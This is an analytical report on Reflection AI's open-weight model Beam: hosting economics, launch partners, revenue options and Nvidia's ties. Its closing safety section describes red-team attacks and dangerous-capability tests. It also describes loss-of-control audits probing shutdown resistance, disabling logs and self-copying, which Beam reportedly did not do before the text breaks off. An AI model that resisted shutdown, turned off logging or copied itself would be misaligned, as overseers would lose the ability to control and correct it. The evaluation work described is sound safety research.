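- A host charges the prices that Marshall reports for Muse Spark Open, with 90% off repeated input.

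At those prices, the earlier example of a bug fix in 20 short turns costs $0.29 with a host. The company's own server costs $425,000 a year, however many bugs Beam fixes on it.

| Bug fixes per day | Own server, cost per fix | Hosted, cost per fix | Hosted, cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $5.82 | $0.29 | $21,000 |
| 2,000 | $0.58 | $0.29 | $212,000 |
| 4,000 | $0.29 | $0.29 | $423,000 |
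| 10,000 | $0.12 | $0.29 | $1,059,000 |

The two cost the same at about 4,000 fixes a day, or ten for each of 400 software engineers. Few companies will reach that volume soon with coding alone. At 200 fixes a day, the company pays about $400,000 extra a year for privacy and independence. A bank might well accept that cost, but a small software firm probably wouldn't.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. If the host gives no discount on repeated input, a hosted fix costs $1.32 and the company's own server pays off at about 900 fixes a day. If Beam needs only ten turns, a hosted fix costs $0.17 and the break-even point rises to about 6,800. A company that already employs people to run such servers could leave out the engineer's salary, which lowers the original estimate of 4,000 to about 1,650. Adding a second server in case the first fails would raise it again.

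The server also has to be fast enough for the workload. Ten thousand fixes a day require 150 million written tokens, or about 1,700 a second if the work is spread over 24 hours. In Inco AI's coding test with 32 requests at once, four chips produced about 1,300 tokens a second without a drafter and 3,600 with one. Two copies of a similar model on eight chips could in theory produce 1,700 a second, though long agent records would slow them down. If all the work arrived within eight office hours, the company would need 5,200 tokens a second, and one server might not be enough.

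Renting chips by the hour is a compromise between the two. The company runs its own copy of Beam in a cloud provider's data center, so it controls the software and the model but not the building. Suppose a B300 rents for $5 an hour. Owning one under the assumptions above costs about $2.50 an hour before staff, so buying is cheaper only if the company uses the chips more than half the time. At that price, renting four chips for 2,000 working hours a year would cost $40,000, so renting is the more sensible way to start for most companies that need a private copy.

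## The launch partners and what each supplies

Companies that want to use Beam without running it themselves can pay another company to run it, and Reflection announced its launch partners partly to show how many options they would have. The partners do very different jobs. One may run Beam for thousands of customers, while another has only made sure that its software can load the files.

| Kind of partner | What it does with the weights | How it usually earns money |
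|---|---|---|
| Cloud platform | Offers the model beside a customer's existing data, with the same logins and the same bill | Tokens or machine rental |
| Inference provider | Runs copies of the model on its own or rented chips and spreads requests among them | Tokens or chip time |
| Serving software | Adds the model's design to an engine so that others can run it | Paid support or hosting, if anything |
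| Hardware maker | Tests and tunes the model on its chips or servers | Equipment sales |
| Fine-tuning company | Trains the model further on a customer's data | Training time or project fees |
| Application company | Builds the model into a product, such as a code editor | Subscriptions |

A single request can involve most of these companies. When a programmer asks a code editor to fix a bug, the application company's harness collects the relevant files and sends them to an inference provider. The provider's serving engine runs Beam on a hardware maker's chips and returns the answer. The programmer pays only the application company and may not know which model produced the answer.

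Serving Beam takes more work than it might seem. Some of its layers use only recent text and others use all of it, so the engine has to manage two kinds of cache. Beam also writes its tool calls as text, which the engine must turn into structured requests that a harness can carry out. An error in that step can make a good model appear to perform poorly. The ready-made configurations that Deutscher describes should spare each partner from solving these problems separately.

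Fine-tuning partners have more left to do, because Reflection's recipes include code but not a customer's training examples. Deutscher describes a "vibe coding" startup, whose users describe a program in ordinary language and let a model write it. The startup could use the recipes to make Beam better at programming, but someone would first have to collect good training examples and decide what counts as a better program.

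Hardware companies were involved well before there was a model. Reflection AI lists among its own news a May 18 announcement by the server maker Dell, made almost five months before Reflection announced Beam. Customers who want a private copy of the model can buy a machine that a server maker has already tested with it.

### AWS and Microsoft

Many of the large companies that Reflection wants as customers already rent computers from Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft. A bank that keeps its records with one of them has a contract and a finished security review, and it may have promised to spend a certain amount there each year. If the bank gets a model through the same cloud, it doesn't have to approve a new supplier, which can take months.

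AWS sells access to open models in two main ways. In Bedrock, AWS runs the model and customers send it prompts. On February 10, AWS added models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai, Moonshot and Alibaba to Bedrock (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models*, 2026). In SageMaker JumpStart, customers deploy their own copy on machines they rent from AWS. On August 27, AWS (2026) announced that it had added Meta's Muse Glimmer and a Qwen model from Alibaba to JumpStart.

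AWS does not seem to have announced Beam on either service, although Reflection rented some of the sandboxes for Beam's training from AWS. Customers can still run Beam on AWS because the license lets them load the weights onto any machine they rent.

| Route on AWS | Who runs the model | What the customer pays for | Who deals with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock | AWS | Tokens, in the usual plan | AWS |
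| SageMaker JumpStart | The customer, with AWS's setup tools | Machine time, busy or idle | AWS for the machines and tools, the customer for its own settings |
| Rented machines and downloaded weights | The customer | Machine time, busy or idle | AWS for the machines, the customer for the rest |

AWS would have to add Beam to Bedrock or JumpStart before customers could get it through either service. JumpStart and rented machines both bill for time, including idle time. At $5 per chip-hour, an eight-chip server left idle from Friday evening to Monday morning (62 hours) costs $2,480.

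Beam is also harder to deploy than the two models AWS added to JumpStart in August. Those have about 30 billion parameters or fewer, so each fits on one large chip even at two bytes per parameter. Beam has 17 times as many parameters as the larger of them and needs several chips working together.

Customers should also check which region, or group of data centers, handles their prompts. Cloud providers typically introduce a model in a few regions first, and some services send requests to another region when the nearest one is busy. A German insurer that must keep its records inside the European Union needs a service that guarantees they will stay there, even if the provider has a data center in Frankfurt.

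Microsoft's model catalog, Foundry, separates the models that Microsoft sells itself from those of partners and the wider community. For the first group, Microsoft runs the model, bills the customer and answers support requests. For the second, the model's supplier generally provides support, even if the charge appears on a Microsoft invoice. Some community models run only on machines that the customer rents by the hour. For a buyer of Beam, the group would matter more than the listing itself, because it determines whom to call when the service breaks.

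### Baseten, Ollama and Hugging Face

Marshall reports that Baseten, an American company that specializes in inference, offers Beam and sets its own price. Baseten sells both shared access to models, billed by the token, and dedicated copies, billed by chip time. Shared access suits a company that sends a few hundred requests a day. A dedicated copy costs more at that volume, but other customers don't slow it down, and it can be a version the customer has fine-tuned.

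Ollama's free program downloads and starts a model with a single command. It is mostly for people who run models on their own computers. Beam is far too big for an ordinary laptop, since even its four-bit weights exceed 280 GB. It might fit on a very expensive desktop. VentureBeat reported that Meta's Muse Spark Open, which has over 60% more parameters, runs on two paired Macs.

Ollama also runs some large models on its own servers and labels them "cloud". Prompts to these models leave the user's computer. The commands look nearly the same as those for local models, so someone who uses Ollama for privacy should check which kind they have started.

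Hugging Face distributes Beam's weights, so almost everyone else depends on it. It lets people download public models for free and earns money from related services, including one that rents out machines loaded with a chosen model and another that forwards prompts to outside hosts and combines the charges into one bill. Customers of the forwarding service have to trust both Hugging Face and the outside host, so they should find out which host receives their data.

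### What partners have and haven't promised

A host doesn't need Reflection's permission to sell Beam, whereas a large company that sells access to Muse Spark Open must have negotiated with Meta. The size of Reflection's partner list therefore mainly shows that Reflection prepared well for the launch. Getting dozens of companies ready for the same morning takes a lot of work, and it saves customers from waiting days or weeks for software that supports the model.

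The list doesn't show that any partner has agreed to buy something from Reflection, or that any partner's customers use Beam. A company that already hosts dozens of models can add another with little effort and remove it later if few people use it. No partner can have exclusive rights to the published weights, because the Apache 2.0 license lets anyone use them.

Partners also have little reason to favor Beam over its competitors. AWS earns money whichever model its customers choose. The six models it added to Bedrock in February were all Chinese, and it called them "the most capable open weights models available today".

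This weakens part of Reflection's sales pitch. A company that worries about sending data to China can already run a Chinese model in an American data center, where the model's maker never sees the prompts. It may still worry about hidden flaws in the weights, or about a law or customer that forbids Chinese models. *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes Beam as an option for Western companies and governments that don't want to use Chinese models or can't. Those that can't are probably the more dependable customers, because they can't switch to a Chinese model even if it is better or cheaper.

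### How Reflection can earn money

Beam cost Reflection more to make than any of its other products, but the company gave it away, and anyone can sell it in competition with Reflection. The company can still earn money in roughly four ways: its own hosted service, support for companies that run Beam themselves, private installations, and work for governments.

The hosted service is the simplest source of revenue, though it earned nothing during the free beta. Other hosts can offer the same weights and undercut any price Reflection later sets, so Reflection can't charge much more than the cost of running them unless its service is faster or more reliable.

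The volumes needed are also enormous. At Muse Spark Open's prices, a company whose agents fix 4,000 bugs a day would pay a host about $423,000 a year. Reflection would need about 4,300 customers of that size for their payments to equal the SpaceX rent of $1.8 billion a year, before it paid for anything else. (Reflection uses those chips for training as well, so the hosted service doesn't have to cover the rent alone. The comparison still gives an idea of the scale.)

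**Support** for free software can be a large business. Red Hat built one by selling tested versions of Linux, security updates and help, and IBM bought it for $34 billion in 2019. If Reflection charged $250,000 a year, about the cost of the engineer that a self-hosting company needs, 140 contracts would bring in the $35 million that FutureSearch expects by the end of 2027. That seems achievable for a company with around 230 employees.

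Reflection has less to support with Beam than Red Hat had with Linux. An operating system needs security fixes for as long as a company uses it. Beam's weights don't change, and much of the software around them comes from other open-source projects that partners can support as well as Reflection can.

Private installations look more promising. The recipes let customers fine-tune Beam, but Reflection has kept the reinforcement learning system, the checked tasks and the experience from the four-week run. Hosts can copy the weights, but they can't quickly gain the same experience. A bank could pay Reflection to train a version of Beam on the bank's own procedures and install it in the bank's data center.

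Reflection AI planned for this kind of work before Beam came out. In July, its website already offered infrastructure and finished solutions along with the model. This business is more like consulting or running data centers than selling tokens. Companies can charge more for it, but each customer takes staff time, so revenue tends to grow only as fast as they can hire.

When hosts take too much of the revenue, a developer may put later versions under a stricter license. The search company Elastic published its search program, Elasticsearch, under Apache 2.0, and AWS sold a hosted version. In 2021, Elastic moved new versions to more restrictive licenses, and AWS developed the last Apache-licensed version into a rival product, OpenSearch. Reflection could likewise release its next model under stricter terms, but hosts could still sell Beam 1.0 under Apache 2.0.

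The comparison is a little reassuring for Reflection because Beam 1.0 is harder to improve than OpenSearch. AWS's programmers could edit OpenSearch a line at a time, but a host would have to do a good deal of expensive training to turn Beam 1.0 into a competitive new model. Language models also go out of date faster than search software, so customers have a stronger reason to move to the original maker's next release.

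### The US government and South Korea

Forlini noted on October 5 that Reflection already had deals with several US government agencies. Two of the deals date from May. Reflection's agreement with the Department of War was part of an effort to put AI on classified networks, and TechCrunch named Nvidia, Microsoft and AWS as other participants in a May 1 headline. On May 22, Axios reported that Reflection would supply AI for the Genesis Mission, a program led by the Department of Energy to speed up scientific research with AI. President Trump had started the program by executive order the previous November.

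Both departments made their agreements before Reflection had a model to show them, so they could not have judged Beam good enough by then. They will still have to test it and approve it for use on their systems. The agreements are better evidence that the government wanted an American supplier of open models and had few to choose from.

Open weights suit classified work because a classified network is cut off from the public internet, so a model has to run inside it. An agency can copy Beam's files onto the network and inspect them. Beam's license also allows military uses that the maker of a closed model may forbid in its terms.

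Closed models can also be used for classified work, because their makers can install them in the separate data centers that cloud companies already operate for it. Microsoft and AWS are part of the same round of agreements, so Reflection has to compete with suppliers that have long experience of government security rules. Reflection also has to give agencies something to pay for, since they can download Beam for free. It could charge for installation, training on secret data, or engineers with security clearances.

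Reflection also wants to sell to foreign governments and plans a data center in South Korea. Its website offers public agencies "sovereign infrastructure", meaning systems a country controls itself. A government that runs Beam in its own data center doesn't have to send its citizens' records abroad, and no foreign company can cut off the model. The government would still depend on foreign suppliers for chips and for the next version of Beam.

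South Korea is an ambitious place to try this. In August 2025, its government chose five domestic teams, including ones led by SK Telecom and LG, to develop national language models, so Korean agencies may have a local alternative for the work that sovereign customers care about most. Beam is also at a disadvantage because web pages in languages other than English made up only 5% of its pretraining text. Reflection would probably need to train a Korean version or attract customers who mainly want a model for code.

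If Reflection helps pay for a data center or commits to renting the chips, it takes on another large fixed cost on top of the SpaceX and Nebius deals. It can wait for customers before spending much if it supplies only the model and software.

### The industry letter on open weights

The technology industry has asked the US government and the public to support open models. Nvidia made the case in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, and Microsoft (2026) published nearly the same text. The letter compares open weights to open-source software, which gave American engineers and entrepreneurs a shared foundation to build on. It argues that US leadership in AI will depend less on having the best model than on an open ecosystem that reaches every sector of the economy.

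The practical argument for open weights is that startups, universities and public institutions can build on an advanced model without paying to train one, and can inspect it, change it and run it on their own equipment. According to the letter, open weights would also increase competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on.

Much of this is right. A university could not have paid for the chips that trained Beam, for example, but it can afford to rent a few and study the model. The comparison with open-source software is less convincing about maintenance. Thousands of people can each contribute a small correction to Linux, but people who fine-tune their own copies of Beam have no practical way of combining their changes into a better Beam. Each new generation of the model is also very expensive to train, so the shared foundation lasts only as long as investors, governments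 or companies with other products keep paying for it.

Nvidia and Microsoft published the letter. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft rents out servers. Economists call these products complements to the models, because people buy more of them when models become cheaper. A company that gets a good model for free has more money left for the computers to run it. Microsoft also has a large stake in OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, so Microsoft can profit from either open or closed models.

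A chip or cloud company benefits from open weights whether or not the model's maker ever earns a profit. Reflection eventually needs to earn one, and the case for wider access doesn't include a way for it to do so. These companies' interests explain that omission, but they don't make the argument wrong.

Reflection and AWS also have different interests when it comes to Chinese models. The letter is about American leadership, but a cloud company earns as much from hosting a Chinese model as an American one. Restrictions on Chinese models would help Reflection by removing its strongest competitors, but would leave AWS with fewer popular models to sell.

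### Use since October

Seven weeks after the weights came out, there is little public evidence of how many companies use Beam. Neither Reflection nor its partners seem to have published revenue from the model, and the free beta makes interest hard to judge because people will try a free service they wouldn't pay for.

Download counts don't reliably show how many companies use Beam, because Hugging Face counts requests for certain files, not users. A testing system that fetches the model every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a bank that downloads Beam once and installs it on 50 servers may add only one. The most committed users are also the hardest to identify, because companies that self-host for privacy rarely announce what they run.

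Traffic on OpenRouter is a better measure of what developers choose when they can switch models easily. Antonoglou told Marshall that models of Beam's size generate the most tokens there. That suggests a large but crowded market, and developers can leave Beam as easily as they can try it. OpenRouter's traffic figures also exclude anyone who buys directly from a host or runs a private copy. Token counts are also slightly unfair to Beam. If it really finishes tasks in half as many tokens as a competitor, it has to do twice as many tasks to match that competitor's traffic.

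Usage will be more telling once Reflection starts charging. Developers who stay with its service, or move to Baseten or other paid hosts, will show that they value Beam enough to pay for it. Renewed contracts would be even stronger evidence, particularly from customers that are free to use Chinese models.

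## Nvidia as investor, chip supplier and maker of rival open models

Nvidia is tied to Beam in more ways than any other company. It owns part of Reflection, made the chips used to train the model, and publishes open models that Beam's customers could use instead. It released two of those models the day before Beam's weights came out.

### The stake and the chips

Nvidia led Reflection's $2 billion round in October 2025 (Riley, *Nvidia reportedly in early talks to buy, acquihire or invest more*, 2026). The Financial Times puts Nvidia's total investment at $800 million, about what Nvidia reportedly put into that round, so it probably stayed out of the 2026 round. If the $8 billion valuation included the new money, Nvidia bought 10% of the company. The 2026 round would have diluted that to about 9%, worth $2.5 billion on paper.

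Some of this money returns to Nvidia indirectly, because Reflection pays SpaceX and Nebius for computers and both buy their chips from Nvidia. The $800 million would cover a little over five months of rent at Colossus 2. Investors worry about such deals because a supplier that funds its customers can make demand look stronger than it is. This is less of a concern here than in some other deals, since Nvidia supplied only about a sixth of the $4.6 billion Reflection has raised.

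Nvidia also designed NVFP4, the most compact format in common use for Beam. Nvidia says the format makes Nemotron 3 Super up to four times faster on its newer Blackwell chips than FP8 does on the older Hopper chips, with no loss in accuracy. That comparison changes both the chip and the format, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the format. Nvidia likes the format because it gives a company that downloads a free NVFP4 model a reason to replace its old chips.

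### Why a chipmaker gives models away

A free model leaves a customer with more money for hardware, but Nvidia gains even more when companies run open models on their own servers instead of sharing a host. Suppose 20 companies each want an agent to fix 200 bugs a day. If they share a host, one eight-chip server costing $500,000 can do the work. If each company buys its own server for privacy, they spend $10 million on 20 servers, and most of the chips are idle most of the time. Even if each bought only the two chips that Beam needs, they would buy 40 chips instead of eight.

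Open models also give Nvidia a wider range of customers. Google trains Gemini on chips it designs itself, and Amazon rents out its own AI chips. Nvidia would be in a weak position if a few such companies supplied all the world's AI. A manufacturer or a bank that downloads a model can't design its own chips, and it will usually buy the ones the software supports best, which are Nvidia's.

*Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington, including Nemotron 4 Super* (Martindale, 2026), published by Tom's Hardware, connects the December announcements to a recent market change in which the United States closed routes for smuggling chips to China and the price of renting chips in Asia fell. Nvidia was meanwhile encouraging companies to run models locally with the slogan "own your own intelligence", and Laskin promotes Beam in almost the same words.

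Reflection and Nvidia both want more companies to run American open models on their own hardware. By signing the July letter on open weights, both also asked policymakers to expand access to computing for startups and researchers. Reflection would benefit from that as a buyer of computing, and Nvidia as a seller.

Nvidia's and Reflection's interests differ on price. Nvidia can treat its models as a marketing expense, and each good Nemotron model makes it harder for Reflection to charge for anything similar. Like AWS, Nvidia earns money whichever model a customer picks, as long as the customer runs it on Nvidia's chips.

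Beam's efficiency, its main selling point, could in theory hurt Nvidia's chip sales. If a company replaces GLM-5.2 with Beam and needs a third of the computation, it needs fewer chips, unless it also gives its agents three times as much work. Nvidia advertises its own models on efficiency too, so it is evidently betting that companies will add that work. The bet seems reasonable for coding agents, whose use has grown quickly as they became cheaper, but less obviously so for jobs with a fixed volume, such as processing an insurer's claims.

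### Nemotron 3 Ultra, Super VL and Bolt

Nemotron is Nvidia's family of language models. The closest to Beam in size is Nemotron 3 Ultra, released on June 4, 2026. It has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active. Nvidia intends it for complex agent work, difficult analysis and reasoning over very large documents and codebases (NVIDIA, 2026). According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens and published the base model, the finished model, quantized versions and the training data.

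Nvidia's base model undercuts Antonoglou's argument that the West lacked a strong one. Nvidia, an investor in Reflection, released it for free four months before Beam came out. By the usual estimate, Nvidia used about twice as much computation to pretrain it as Reflection used for Beam.

Nemotron 3.5 Super VL followed on October 15. It has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active, and handles images, documents and video as well as text. NVIDIA (2026) suggests using it for coding, web research, cybersecurity, and extracting information from tables and charts. It can take in a million tokens and runs on a single DGX Spark, Nvidia's desktop machine, as gen-ai.news (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL*.

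It fits because its weights take up about 68 GB in NVFP4 and the desktop has 128 GB of memory. The machine reads about 273 GB a second from memory, and each token needs nearly 7 GB of active parameters. Without speculative decoding, one user therefore gets at most about 40 tokens a second, which is enough for one programmer but slow for a department.

Nvidia trained Super VL on about 26 trillion tokens, then on 3.8 million examples and in 100 open reinforcement learning environments, as Dotson reported in *Nvidia expands Nemotron LLM family with hyper-efficient models for agentic systems* (2026). Nvidia released datasets on subjects including tool use, finance, long documents and safety. It says the model is comparable to its largest reasoning models at a fifth of their size.

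It also advertises up to five times the throughput of other open models of that size on a single chip. But the chart behind the claim compares Super VL's speed on Baseten's service, over 600 tokens a second, with Inkling Small's. A host's speed depends on its chips and settings, so a company may not get the same ratio on its own server. The claim also doesn't cover Beam, which is four times as large.

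Nvidia's customer examples are specialized versions of Super VL, which Scale AI, Ramp and AI21 trained further for their own work. Nvidia lists gains such as 40 times lower inference cost, 10 times lower latency and 40% higher accuracy, which look like the best results from several projects. These results support fine-tuning a small model for a narrow job, whereas Reflection offers one large model for general coding.

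Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on the same day for still smaller machines. The model is derived from Super VL and has 74 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Dotson describes it as a model for everyday work on a workstation or PC, including writing and debugging code. At two bits per parameter, the weights take about 18.5 GB, which leaves 5.5 GB of a 24 GB graphics card for everything else. Two bits allow only four values before scaling, so the quality is worth checking carefully.

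Unsloth's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, a copy converted for llama.cpp, which runs models locally, lists two Nvidia collections of training data and an OpenMDW 1.1 license. Nvidia also planned to release a tiny version, Bolt E4B, in late October. It needs 4 GB and is for devices such as wearables and car dashboards.

| Model | Total and active parameters | Smallest practical hardware | Published with the weights |
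|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion, 55 billion | Two B300 chips in NVFP4 | Base model, quantized versions, training data |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion, 12 billion | One data center chip, or a DGX Spark for light use | Quantized version, datasets, fine-tuning guides |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt | 74 billion, 9 billion | One 24 GB graphics card | Training datasets |
| Beam | 501 billion, 23.4 billion | Two B300 chips in NVFP4 | Drafter, fine-tuning recipes, evaluation tools |

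(The B300 figures are estimates from the size of the weights.)

Reflection is competing with Nvidia, a much larger organization. The acknowledgments in Nvidia's technical report *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) list more than 60 people whose first names begin with A. Reflection has about 230 employees in total.

### Berlin and Washington

On October 21, five days after Beam's weights came out, Nvidia presented a wider set of open models in Berlin. *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe's Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists models for searching documents, making predictions from business records, training robots, driving vehicles, designing proteins and calibrating quantum computers. Most of these don't compete with Beam.

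Nvidia's sales pitch does compete with Reflection's. Nvidia told European organizations that they could customize its models with local data and run them on "infrastructure they control", which is close to what Reflection offers governments. Nvidia can also name more customers. SAP, Salesforce, Shopify and Accenture are among the companies working with Nemotron models and datasets, and 22 named partners help others customize them. The partners include Baseten, which hosts Beam, and Nebius, which rents chips to Reflection.

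Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 Super, a model for coding and office work, at its GTC conference in Washington on December 1. Nvidia says a new architecture will let it generate tokens five times faster. The model isn't due until early 2027, so a company choosing now can't test it or work out what server it needs. Reflection may still lose some sales because buyers in no hurry can wait a few months to compare it with Beam.

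Nvidia also introduced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, which makes quick choices inside an agent or application. An agent could use such a model to decide which tool to call, and use a larger model like Beam only for the difficult steps.

### Beam or Nemotron on a company's own server

A maker of machine parts wants a model to fix bugs in its ordering software and check scanned drawings against customers' orders. The customers' contracts forbid sending the drawings to an outside host.

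Beam can't do the second job because it handles only text. Super VL can do both on one chip. Under the earlier assumptions about hardware, electricity and space, a B300 costs about $21,900 a year, so the choice comes down to these two arrangements:

| Arrangement | Chips | Cost per year before staff |
|---|---|---|
| Super VL for both jobs | 1 | $21,900 |
| Beam for code, Super VL for drawings | 3 | $65,600 |

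Adding Beam costs about $43,800 a year. If an engineer costs $125 an hour, Beam has to save about 350 hours a year more than Super VL would to cover that, or seven hours a week. That is unlikely with five programmers, but 100 programmers would each need to save only about four more minutes a week, so even a small advantage in coding would justify the extra chips.

It is hard to tell from published results whether Beam has that advantage. Nvidia's comparison of Super VL with its largest models is vague, and Beam's lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra on Surge AI's tax test was about two successful attempts. The company should give both models a few hundred of its own old bugs and count how many each one fixes and how many tokens each one writes. Beam does nearly twice as much computation per token, so it's cheaper to run only if it writes about half as much.

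Super VL is also much easier to retrain. Adjusting all its parameters by the common method takes about 1,900 GB of memory, which fits on one server with eight B300s, while Beam needs about 8,000 GB. An adapter is enough for many jobs, but a company that wants to teach a model an unusual programming language might want to adjust all the parameters. Nvidia has also published datasets used to train Super VL, so a company can tell its customers at least part of what the model learned from.

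Super VL is the sensible starting point for this company. Beam would be the better first test for a software firm with several hundred programmers and no scanned documents.

### The reported talks

The Financial Times reported on October 10, five days after the announcement of Beam, that Nvidia was in talks to invest more in Reflection or buy it. People with direct knowledge of the matter said the talks were at an early stage and could lead to an agreement within weeks, but could still end without one.

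According to Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to buy Reflection AI or deepen its $800m stake*, Nvidia could supply Reflection with more chips, increase its stake or buy the company. It could also hire Reflection's staff and license its technology without buying the company. This arrangement, known as an acqui-hire, might avoid a long regulatory review. Bloomberg's source mentioned only more investment or computing power, and said the two sides had not agreed on terms.

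Neither company commented publicly at the time, and neither immediately responded to a Reuters request for comment made outside business hours (*Nvidia in talks to invest further in Reflection AI or buy it*, 2026). Eight weeks later, no deal appears to have been announced. FutureSearch's timeline, updated after Reflection's November technical report, lists the talks but no agreement. The "coming weeks" have passed, which makes a quick deal less likely, though companies often negotiate for months.

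Nvidia could afford to buy Reflection, whose last funding round implies a value of about $27.5 billion. In September, Nvidia agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, and its December 2025 license for technology from the chip startup Groq reportedly cost $20 billion.

The Groq deal may be a reason for caution. Groq's chief executive and other senior people moved to Nvidia, while Groq kept its cloud business. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid antitrust review, according to a September New York Times report cited by Constantin. An Nvidia spokesman told the Times that the deal showed "the American system working as designed". Repeating the arrangement with Reflection during that investigation would invite the same scrutiny.

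The form of a deal matters a lot to Reflection's customers. More money or chips from Nvidia would help Reflection pay its rent and keep its engineers. If Nvidia bought the whole company, it would normally take over the contracts too. An acqui-hire could be the worst outcome for a bank that pays Reflection for support, because its contract might remain with a company whose engineers had left. The bank could keep using Beam 1.0 under its license in any case, but it should ask for a contract that says who will provide support if the staff move.

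A purchase would also give Nvidia two competing model families, Nemotron and Beam. Nvidia might keep both, or it might move Reflection's reinforcement learning team to Nemotron and stop developing Beam. The second seems quite plausible, since the team's experience would be useful for any model and Nvidia has little need for two general coding models.

### Ally or sole supplier

On a favorable reading, Nvidia is paying for an American open ecosystem that would otherwise be much weaker. It backed Reflection a year before there was a model to judge. It publishes more of its own training data than Reflection does, which helps universities and competitors as well as customers. According to the Financial Times, the Trump administration hopes Reflection will rival cheap Chinese open models. Investors who want quick profits from selling a model have little reason to fund one that anybody can copy,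 so a backer that earns its money elsewhere is valuable.

The Business Index's *Nvidia Is in Talks to Buy America's Answer to DeepSeek* (2026) warns that the open alternative "may come with strings attached". Reflection depends on Nvidia for chips, has relied on it for money, and competes with its models. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will also own the site where people download Beam. Renting computing power from other companies gives Reflection only limited independence, because they buy Nvidia's chips too. Nvidia also invested in Nebius in 2024.

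Reflection's plans could deepen the dependence. FutureSearch lists a memorandum for a 250-megawatt data center in South Korea with the retail group Shinsegae. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that is enough power for about 125,000 chips. At the server price used earlier, they would cost almost $8 billion, or ten times what Nvidia invested. If the project goes ahead on Nvidia's chips, the sales will more than recoup Nvidia's investment in Reflection, even if Beam never earns a profit.

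The July letter argued that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one provider and increase competition in chips as well as models. For Beam's users, that is partly true. The BF16 edition doesn't depend on Nvidia's four-bit format, and the serving engine vLLM also runs on AMD's chips. AMD's MI355X has as much memory as a B300 and supports a similar four-bit format, so a company could convert the weights and probably run Beam on two MI355Xs. Beam would run somewhat slower at first, because Reflection most likely wrote its fused kernels for Nvidia's hardware.

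Reflection would find it much harder to switch. It built and debugged its training software on thousands of GB300s, and moving to another supplier would mean repeating much of that work while competitors kept releasing models. Reflection therefore has little bargaining power with Nvidia, and will have even less if it needs to raise money before it has paying customers.

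## Safety testing and safeguards once the weights are public

Reflection can't recall the weights it published on October 16, so anyone who wants to exploit a dangerous flaw in Beam 1.0 can keep using that version after Reflection fixes the flaw. The company therefore had to consider what people could do with an altered Beam as well as how the original behaves.

Reflection's full account of its safety tests came in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, almost five weeks after the weights.

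### The second model

Reflection made Beam by merging a coding expert with a second model, a conversational expert that the company also calls the safety and alignment teacher. Reflection doesn't appear to have released this second model separately, so users get its behavior only through Beam.

To train the teacher, Reflection gave another model its written safety policy and had it draft several reasoned answers to each request. A judge model threw out answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer quoted the policy, and the teacher learned from the result without seeing the policy. This suits open weights, because anyone who runs their own copy of Beam controls the prompt and could delete a policy placed there.

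Safety examples made up 1.6% of the teacher's imitation data and 5% of its reinforcement learning mix. Reinforcement learning raised the teacher's refusal of harmful requests by 8.3% in relative terms, but lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger partly reversed both changes. In an early comparison, a 501-billion-parameter teacher refused harmless requests about half as often as a 100-billion-parameter one, but was slightly worse at refusing harmful requests.

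### Ratings for dangerous capabilities

Reflection rated Beam "Limited" in all four areas covered by its own Open Safety Framework: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The rating means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders compared with similar open models.

| Test | Beam's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory knowledge of dangerous human pathogens | 61% | Highest of 13 open models; 31% beats the median expert |
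| Practical virology | 52% | Tied for third of 13; experts scored 21% |
| Chemistry related to weapons | 62% | Other models' scores ranged from 59% to 78% |
| Designing DNA fragments with software tools | 82% | 11th of 13 |
| Refusing high-risk biology requests | 65% | Second of 13 |

In the first row, Beam has the highest score on the pathogen test, about twice the level that beats a typical expert, but it still counts as Limited because four other open models scored within one point of it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) describes a different approach, in which developers set capability thresholds and check whether a model is approaching them. Unlike those thresholds, Reflection's baseline rises when competitors release stronger models. If every open developer uses a relative test, capabilities can rise a long way in steps that each look immaterial.

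The relative test is still reasonable for a single release, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 would have been available even if Beam had been withheld. But the test is of little use for judging how dangerous open models are as a group.

Reflection also ran a small trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. Each had five hours to plan, on paper, how to reconstruct a historical pandemic virus. Ten had help from Beam and ten from Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group 6.6, but one Kimi user accounted for about 85% of that group's total.

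The trial is too small to support Reflection's conclusion that neither model gives novices material help. Even if Beam enabled one novice in five to make real progress, there would be an 11% chance that none in a group of ten did. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can only compare Beam with Kimi K3. Its results don't cover people with relevant training.

Reflection tested Beam's ability to carry out cyberattacks with 50 private hacking exercises from the security company Irregular. Beam solved 9 of the 14 easy exercises and about half of the 21 medium ones. It solved the second-highest number of hard exercises in the comparison, but not the single expert one. Reflection describes Beam as a capable assistant for routine attacks that can't carry out a difficult intrusion from start to finish. Reflection ran the exercises in Mirror, a harness it had not tuned for security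 work. People who download Beam can build a better harness, which Reflection acknowledges could raise the score materially.

Reflection also hired outside testers. Gray Swan, which specializes in attacking AI models, used an automated attacker to attempt each of 50 biology and 50 chemistry scenarios up to 200 times. Reflection cites outside evaluations to support its biological and chemical ratings.

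### An agent that copied itself

In the loss-of-control tests, an AI auditor gave Beam ordinary agent tasks that also offered a chance to weaken human control over it. The tests covered 16 scenarios, with 20 audits each. Beam never resisted a shutdown or undermined oversight, for example by turning off its own logs.

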